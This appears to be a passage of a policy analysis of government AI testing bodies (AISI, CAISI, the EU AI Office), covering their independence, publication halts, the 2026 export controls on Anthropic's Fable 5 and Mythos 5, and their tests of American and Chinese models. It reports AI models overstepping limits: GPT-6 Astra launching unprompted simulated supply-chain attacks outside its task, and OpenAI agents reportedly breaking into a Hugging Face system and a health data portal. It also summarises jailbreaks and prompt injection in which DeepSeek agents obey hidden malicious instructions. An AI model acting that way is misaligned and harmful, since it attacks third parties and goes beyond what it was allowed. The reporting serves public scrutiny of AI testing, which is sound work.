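One argument for a closer link with the White House is that the centre had little influence without one, and an independent testing body does the public little good if nobody consults it. The centre has a small budget, and by August it had stopped publishing its reports, which puzzled Congress. In the summer the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies, and did not name the centre among the participants.

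The president's support could bring money and persuade other agencies to lend their specialists. It might also make developers less willing to refuse access. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which know things about foreign attackers that a standards agency cannot learn by itself. British experience supports this part of the argument. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design of Zero Energy. AISI has been in the Cabinet Office, close to the Prime Minister, since July 2026, and still published its striking results in December.

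Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a drawback in the choice of Clayton and Michael. He told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A tester that mainly serves the intelligence agencies may get better at finding cyber risks but neglect these other concerns.

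Most of the benefits don't depend on an informal arrangement, however. Congress can raise the budget, and CAISI's agreements with developers already provide for classified testing and for experts from other agencies. The US government also has a long-standing way to give the White House early information without giving it control. Under written rules, the president's Council of Economic Advisers sees the monthly employment figures shortly before publication, but the statisticians decide what the figures are. CAISI could brief the White House on similar terms and record who saw which draft and when. Informal reporting leaves no such record, so staff who had resisted pressure could not easily show it.

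### Legal forms that protect a tester

AISI and CAISSI have two of the weaker legal forms available to a testing body. The table sets them beside two stronger ones.

| Legal form | Example | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | AISI | Political hiring of ordinary staff, if civil service law is strong | Moving, renaming or closing the unit; cutting its budget; holding back its reports |
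| Office inside a standards agency | CAISSI | Some day-to-day pressure, because the agency has a scientific reputation to protect | Dismissing the director; rewriting the tasks; going round the agency's head |
| Executive agency | The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA | Routine interference, through a separate chief executive, accounts and published terms | Closing or merging the agency without a new law |
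| Statutory body with fixed terms and its own budget line | The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility | Quiet closure, hidden cuts, and dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Bypassing the body; leaving posts vacant; changing the law |

Civil service rules protect AISI more than its own status does. British law generally requires departments to choose officials on merit after open competition, and officials keep their jobs when the government changes. This protection does not always hold for the most senior officials. Kwasi Kwarteng removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's top official, on becoming chancellor in September 2022.

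CAISI's place inside NIST should in theory put a scientific agency between the testers and the politicians. NIST has measured things for industry since 1901 and loses credibility if people think its measurements depend on who is president. But the president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent and can remove him. While Raman heads both NIST and the centre, there is no separate NIST director between the White House and the head of the centre.

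Turning AISI into an executive agency would give it a chief executive who is personally responsible for its spending, and a public document setting out what ministers may and may not ask of it. This would make interference easier to notice. But ministers can close an executive agency almost as easily as a unit inside a department. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the British health secretary announced the end of Public Health England, an executive agency, and the government closed it the next year without an Act of Parliament.

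The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up by an Act of 2011, is a useful model for a stronger testing body because its forecasts often embarrass the government that pays for it. The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Its funding has a separate line in the Treasury's budget, so a cut would be visible to Parliament. Even so, Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without asking the OBR for a forecast, though it had offered to prepare one. A government could bypass an independent AI tester in the same way by sending a sensitive model to another body. The US already has such an alternative, since the National Security Agency leads the review under Executive Order 14409.

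A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits dismissal. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but the president may end it early. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. The law gives members of the Federal Trade Commission stronger protection by naming the grounds for removing them. Trump still dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without citing any of those grounds, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect before deciding whether the protection was constitutional. A British statute would probably protect a tester better than an American one with the same wording.

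Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for a law that makes the US centre a permanent unit within NIST. The law would stop a president from closing the centre by order, but it would not have saved Burns's job unless it also restricted dismissals. It would also need a deadline for filling the director's post, because a government can avoid the rules on appointments by leaving an acting director in charge.

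Strong protection has drawbacks. A fixed term also protects a director who is incompetent or too friendly with developers, and to remove one the government would have to prove misconduct or wait for the term to end. A body with few ties to ministers may also get less help from them when a developer refuses access, which matters most where testing is voluntary. For AISI, a sensible compromise would be a statute that lets the government decide how much to spend and which risks have priority, but gives the director the final say on methods, the order of tests and the wording of findings.

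## What is published and what a test result can change

AISI and CAISI can't stop a release themselves, so their influence depends on whom they tell about their findings. A developer may fix the problem, a government may use other powers against the model, and the public may press both to act. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. That month the Commerce Department also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models for nearly three weeks. No government test appears to have prompted the controls.

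### Who can change a report before publication

A testing body has good reason to show a developer its draft report, because the developer may notice mistakes, such as a wrongly configured model. The tester keeps control of its conclusions if the developer can only point out errors. But a developer that can delay the report can hold back bad results until after the launch, and one with a veto can suppress them entirely.

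Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix it, then publish the flaw whether or not the maker is ready. This well-tried compromise gives the maker time to protect its customers but stops it from keeping the finding secret. A similar deadline would suit reports on weak safeguards in AI models.

AISI's and CAISI's testing agreements do not appear to be public in full, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay or veto a report. According to a column in Financial Express, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that private evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for them to have editorial independence.

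The columnist proposes rules that would also suit public bodies. A company could challenge errors, supply more evidence and identify information whose publication would create a credible security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement with the company. Recording the cuts matters most, because readers who know something is missing can ask about it. The rules would have to bind government officials too, since they can also delay or soften a draft.

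### What reaches the public

AISI publishes a good deal. It released its results for Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it disclosed in its Zero Energy report the router error that weakened the test. But it published the Zero Energy results weeks after OpenAI issued the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers may already have been using the model.

Few of CAISI's assessments seem to have led to a public report. The AI Office has not yet published an evaluation of a model, and the AI Act requires it to protect developers' trade secrets.

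Sometimes the public hears of a result only from the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards of the company's Fable 5 model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Earlier that month, CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing, and no CAISI report on these safeguards seems to be available. Anthropic's summary may be fair, but readers can't find out which attacks the researchers tried, how long they had, or whether they had reservations.

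System cards have the same weakness, because the developer chooses which of the tester's findings to include. A testing body could deal with this by publishing its own short summary whenever a developer cites its results.

### The halt of June 2026

By the week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal attributed this account to people familiar with the matter in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

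Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. They were also annoyed that the order gave a new group work they thought CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

OpenAI and other companies urged officials to preserve CAISI's role. They may have done so because its staff are competent, as OpenAI's head of global affairs said, or because they preferred a civilian agency to security officials who might slow their releases. Capture by industry does not explain the halt well, because the instruction reportedly came from officials who wanted security to count for more, and at least one large developer wanted a stronger CAISI.

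The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. The White House completed the order's testing framework in early August, but CAISI's reports did not resume. Congress began asking about the halt that month, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewrite of an Associated Press story. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The administration does not appear to have publicly explained why the halt continued.

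Losing the right to publish weakens CAISI more than it would weaken a regulator. A regulator that finds a dangerous flaw can order the company to fix it without publishing anything. CAISI can only ask for a fix, and if it can't publish, a developer can ignore the request without fear of a critical report.

### The unpublished framework and the case for secrecy

The August framework is also secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. CBS News found in September that the framework was still secret.

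There are good reasons to keep some test details secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. If the government published the requests it uses to test safeguards, a developer could train its filters to block exactly those requests, and the model would look safer than it was. Developers might aim for scores just below a public threshold, much as auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just below the legal limit. Foreign spies could also use scores for unreleased models to work out which company's weights were most worth stealing.

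In Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should stay classified but argues that the government could publish the rest. He says the evaluation criteria and the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" would be of little use to an attacker. The government has also not disclosed which companies it invited or how it decides which partners get early access, so people can suspect that a company won approval through its political connections, or that the government held a model back because it disliked the company.

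A secret review can still find a flaw that the developer then fixes, so Londoño goes too far when he says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But he is right that such a review can't reassure anyone outside it. He also asks whether a developer could still be liable for damage if the government approved its model but its safety claims were false.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US centre in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants CAISI to publish some of its evaluations and keep others classified. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) proposes starting with biological defence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-made material to its source. He responds to the objection that publication shows adversaries what to evade by saying that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public. NIST developed its newest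 encryption standards in the open, and he thinks people trust them because of that.

The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. An encryption method stays safe when everyone knows it because its security depends on a secret key, but a published way around a model's safeguards works until the developer blocks it. Taylor's argument therefore supports publishing definitions, methods, and time and token limits, but not test questions that are still in use or attacks that still work.

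### From advice to a power to block

A tester can advise the developer, who then decides what to do. It can also warn its own government privately, so officials can prepare defences or use other powers. A body with legal authority can block the release or set conditions on it, such as a better filter or a small first group of customers.

| What can follow a test | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
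| Advice to the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private warning to government | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the Commission |
| Condition on release | No | No, though the Commerce Department has used export licences | The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious risk |
| Block | No | No, though export controls can have this effect | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

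Advice to developers has the best-documented results. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Amazon's researchers found a flaw in Fable 5, and CAISI tested the filter that Anthropic built in response.

Delays are harder to trace to a test. In late June 2026 OpenAI showed officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company complied but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government published no test result to explain its request. There seems to be no public case in which a testing body's finding alone delayed a frontier model.

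Governments can also make test results matter through what they buy. Taylor suggests that federal agencies require sellers of AI systems to supply evidence from public tests, including what each test checked and how uncertain the result is. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995. A developer with a poor result could still release its model but might lose government customers. This would matter less to a company that sells mainly to the public.

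### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations tried to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

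On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

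Lutnick used export-control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and, as Lawfare explains, avoids the public consultation that new rules normally need. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
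- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The legal argument had weak points. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule covering a defined set of countries to restrict foreign nationals of every country. He also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Treating access to a model as an export was also new. No court appears to have ruled on these questions before the government lifted the controls.

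As far as the public record shows, a report from Amazon led to the restriction. Amazon's researchers had found a way to word requests that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

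Anthropic denies this. It says every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others could check it on the same models if they had Amazon's report.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details when they first asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

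On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

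Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Executive Order 14409 authorises no mandatory licensing, but Lutnick could still decide whether a particular model stayed on sale because a different law gave him that power.

The restriction also affected later testing. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and significant computing power for testing and research. Better access should improve the tests, but CAISI gained some of it after its parent department used a power that CAISI doesn't have. The testers will also rely more on help from a company they test.

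The letter would also have applied to AISI, since most of its staff are foreign nationals under US law. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards days earlier. An American minister could therefore make a foreign tester's access depend on a US licence even if the two had no dispute.

That month, the government made an informal request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, whereas it gave Anthropic a formal order with penalties. This difference alone doesn't prove favouritism. Fable 5 was already on sale and Amazon had reported a way round its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 had not yet been released and OpenAI agreed to the request.

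Such comparisons would be easier if governments and developers agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone steps in. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its current proposal is to score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily other people could find the method. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's method would score low on the first of these. Developers would benefit from a lenient scale, so someone independent should review it.

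### How a power to block attracts pressure

A tester that can block a release is harder to ignore, but developers also have more reason to capture it. Laffont and Tirole's model gives an idea of how much more. Suppose a new AI model would earn its developer $100 million a week, and a bad result would delay it by three weeks, costing the developer $300 million. If it costs the developer five dollars to provide a favour worth one dollar to the tester, it could offer favours worth up to $60 million for a mild report. If a bad result led only to embarrassing articles that cost the developer $10 million, the limit would be $2 million.

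Competitors would have a reason to push for a delay to a company's model, because it would help them sell their own. A government in a dispute with the developer would also have a reason to push for a delay.

A power to block also works badly when testing is voluntary. A developer worried that a bad result could block its launch can withhold the model from testers or submit it late. The power therefore needs to be paired with a legal right of access to models, as in the EU.

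Testers with this power might also become too cautious, because the public blames officials for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices a useful product they delayed. Anthropic argued in June that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was defending its own product, but a rule against any jailbreak would stop nearly every release, because no tester has found a way to make safeguards unbreakable.

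Governments can reduce these dangers by having one body test models and another decide whether they can be released. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. The transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the board addresses to the secretary. An AI tester could likewise publish a recommendation to delay a model, and a minister would have days, rather than months, to accept it or give reasons for refusing. A developer would gain less from influencing the tester, because the minister could still act on other evidence. The developer would have more reason to lobby the minister, but the minister could only overrule the tester in public.

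Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, said the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Lutnick's letter, which gave no reason and applied "until further notice", supports his criticism. A law could require written reasons, an independent repeat of the test behind the decision, a date on which the block ends unless the government renews it, and a quick court appeal. The government could have met all these requirements in June without publishing Amazon's method.

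## How public bodies have tested models from other countries

AISI has tested American models before release, with the developers' consent. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, but it reportedly dropped the request the following month. Institutes from several countries have also run joint exercises on models already on the market, and CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models without needing anyone's permission.

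### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The UK's AISI tested Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the new US institute under an agreement between the two governments. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. NIST published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December, each a few weeks after the model's release.

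The institutes agreed on the subjects, but each ran its own tests. Both covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also tried to get round the safeguards. Each compared the new model with older ones. The table gives some of the scores, with the best older model's score in brackets.

| Model and skill | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cyber | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
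| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software and AI development | 57% (48%) | 66% (64%) |
| o1, cyber | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |

The institutes agreed that Claude was at least slightly better than its predecessors on software, but they disagreed about both models on cyber. In the American tests, Claude scored just below the best older model and o1 scored well above it. In the British tests, Claude scored higher than the best older model and o1 scored lower.

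Most of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. The US institute used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. AISI mixed public challenges with private ones it had written, and its figures in the table cover only tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The samples were also small. On the American test, Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5 per cent), one fewer than the older model (35 per cent). o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no other model in the comparison had solved.

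The American result suggested that o1 was a clear advance in hacking, but the British one suggested a step back. This could happen without either institute being biased, so a gap between a home tester's score and a foreign tester's score does not by itself show favouritism.

The institutes agreed most clearly about Claude's safeguards. The US institute got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. AISI added its own jailbreaks and also got past the safeguards routinely. This finding is fairly robust because two teams reached it with partly different methods. Both governments published it under their own names, and Anthropic continued to give both institutes access.

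### AISI's tests of American models since 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested far more models than it has written about. It evaluated more than 30 between November 2023 and its first trends report, and shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In January 2026 a parliamentary question noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models are being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So outsiders usually learn about AISI's access only when AISI or the developer chooses to mention it, and they can't tell how often developers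 have refused access.

Britain's best-known test of an American model was of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI quickly published its cyber results, and two days later the government wrote an open letter to British business leaders about the increased danger of cyber attacks. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, thought few governments had ever reacted so fast to a new model. He partly credits AISI's unusual terms of employment. It can pay technical experts about double a normal civil service salary, because the government counts the cost as research spending, and it has a faster procedure for approving new staff. But he found that AISI had no power to make a developer act on its findings.

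AISI worked quickly, but it tested an early version of the model. According to thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI later tested the final version and found a substantial gap in ability between the two. The April report therefore understated the ability of the model Anthropic's partners were using. AISI could correct this only because Anthropic let it test again.

AISI also had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both, and presented this as a sign that Britain was "not a bystander" in AI security. By then, both models had been offline for four days because of Lutnick's letter, and nobody in Britain could use either.

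In September AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. One test checked whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) without being asked. The attack was simulated, and its targets were outside the model's assigned task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off, so the figure does not describe the product customers use.

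This result is less flattering than a high score in a hacking test, because attacking strangers unprompted is a flaw in a model. AISI published it on 28 September, about three and a half weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI still gave AISI its next Astra model in November. This is some evidence that a developer will tolerate an embarrassing report from a foreign tester, though OpenAI may have been under pressure to look cooperative after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

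### Joint exercises by the network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. It dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name fits the network's exercises, which have mostly been about methods of measurement.

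All the exercises used models that were already available, which made the testing much easier to organise. Ten governments would struggle to agree with a developer on how to handle an unreleased model, but any of them can download an open-weight one.

| Exercise | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers about a given text, performance in several languages |
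| Languages, 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agents, 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyber attacks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results, even though everyone tested the same model. For example, one team might word the instructions slightly differently or allow the model a longer answer. Institutes that want comparable scores therefore have to agree on many small settings beforehand.

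For the exercise on languages, the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin to Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the strength of safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. A good result in English is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will respond in Kiswahili or Telugu.

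The teams also compared people's judgments of whether each answer was acceptable with those of another language model. The automatic scoring was more reliable in some languages than in others. This matters because automatic scoring is the only cheap way to score thousands of answers, and an institute with no Telugu speakers would not notice mistakes in the Telugu scores. Foreign testers have an advantage here that is unrelated to politics, because they know languages and local crimes that the developer's staff may not.

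Singapore led the part of the agents exercise on leaks and fraud, and AISI led the part on cyber attacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the network's account, states that the exercise's main aim was to find problems in the testing methods, not to judge the models.

The exercises have made it easier for institutes to check one another's work, but they have not shown that a group of countries can test a frontier model before release. The whole network is not known to have jointly tested an unreleased model. Several members have small institutes, and it's doubtful that all of them could protect an unreleased model from theft.

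### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It covered three open-weight models by the company DeepSeek, namely R1, an updated R1 from May 2025, and V3.1. DeepSeek had published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, so CAISI could download them and run them on its own servers. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) gives these main results:

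- The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.
- GPT-5-mini cost about 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, such as an email telling the agent to send a password to a stranger.
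- With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

The evaluation came from a political instruction. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's views. Lutnick cited the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which is also an argument for buying American AI.

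In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued that the report presented ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a threat to national security, and that CAISI had found no back door, malicious code or secret transfer of data. The report covers price, which fits his suspicion because price has no obvious bearing on security but matters a great deal to a company choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier. CAISI also ran no matching test of whether the American models repeat the US government's talking points.

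The comparison of safeguards was also somewhat uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic run GPT-5 and Opus 4 on their own servers, where they can add filters, but a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights has to add its own. The comparison included gpt-oss, another open-weight model, which partly answers this objection.

None of this makes the numbers wrong. Hijacking and jailbreaks are real dangers, and the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too big for small choices of method to explain. Anyone with the computing power can also download the same weights and repeat the test, which is DeepSeek's best protection against a dishonest American tester. The weakness is more in the choice of tests and in how the government used the results. A tester can be accurate on every benchmark and still serve trade policy if its government decides which benchmarks to run and which countries' models to test.

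CAISI has since assessed other Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

This record is hard to compare with AISI's. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models weeks or months after release, so its findings could warn users but could not lead to a fix before launch. However, it had the complete weights and did not have to worry about losing access to the next model. AISI gets earlier access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but either company can withdraw it. CAISI's harshness towards DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a Chinese developer that voluntarily submitted an unreleased model, and no such case is known.

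### The dispute over AISI's access in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on 1 September 2026, without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable US organisations had received it for testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, but that is hard to check because the government keeps no public list of such tests. British officials feared the exclusion was part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

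Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. It announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That wording suggests that the government had some influence over who got the model. The Cabinet Office replied to ITPro's questions by pointing to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had just tested.

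AISI was also having difficulties with Parliament. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee first requested a meeting in July, but AISI did not confirm the request until the week of 7 September, and then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and asked for an answer by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

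Later that month Mint reported that de Zoete had acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's latest model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. It is unclear whether this letter was his reply to Byrne. De Zoete said that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent jumps in ability across the industry. He was in effect arguing that AISI does not need to test every model. That is reasonable if the missing model resembles one AISI has tested, but AISI can hardly know whether it does without testing it.

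On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. Sean Cairncross, who heads the US office, was also one of the officials who had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Kelly connected the request with the models the two companies had released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

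CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that officials said they wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. They had some reason for concern, since Australian officials had disclosed the day before CNA's report that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American government software, American officials would understandably want to fix them before anyone else, even an ally, has the model.

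According to Stan, a senior official told Politico more bluntly that the companies were American and that the US had treated every new frontier model this way. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what happened to Mythos 5.1. A policy of US testing first would delay AISI's access by days or weeks. But American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the government had presumably finished testing it, and more than three weeks later there was still no sign that AISI had received it. Either the review continued after the launch, or the aim was broader than the official said. The reports also don't give a date for the White House's request. If the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, the White House must have made it in August or earlier.

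It is also unclear why the request affected the two companies differently, if it did. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the US government's own review, so the government may have finished reviewing it sooner. Anthropic also had more to lose from annoying the government, after the export controls in June and its dispute with the Pentagon.

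The timing was awkward for the British government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had gone to the United Nations in New York to present Britain as an honest broker between countries on AI and AISI as a leading body in AI safety, and had met President Trump there on 22 September. Trump called the idea of worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the request without publicly criticising it, and said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. Four days after the Politico report, AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's unprompted attacks, so the dispute had not made it less willing to publish findings about American models it already had.

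On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters interpreted this as a sign of a softer attitude towards international work on AI safety, in a story published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 9 October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This was also a change for the administration, which had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements.

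The story gave no reason for the reversal, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. British diplomacy may have helped, American officials may have decided that AISI's tests were useful to them, or the review of the models may have ended.

### Access since the reversal

Both companies gave AISI new models in November, which is better evidence of the reversal than a single newspaper report.

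| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Yes, in an early version |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Yes |
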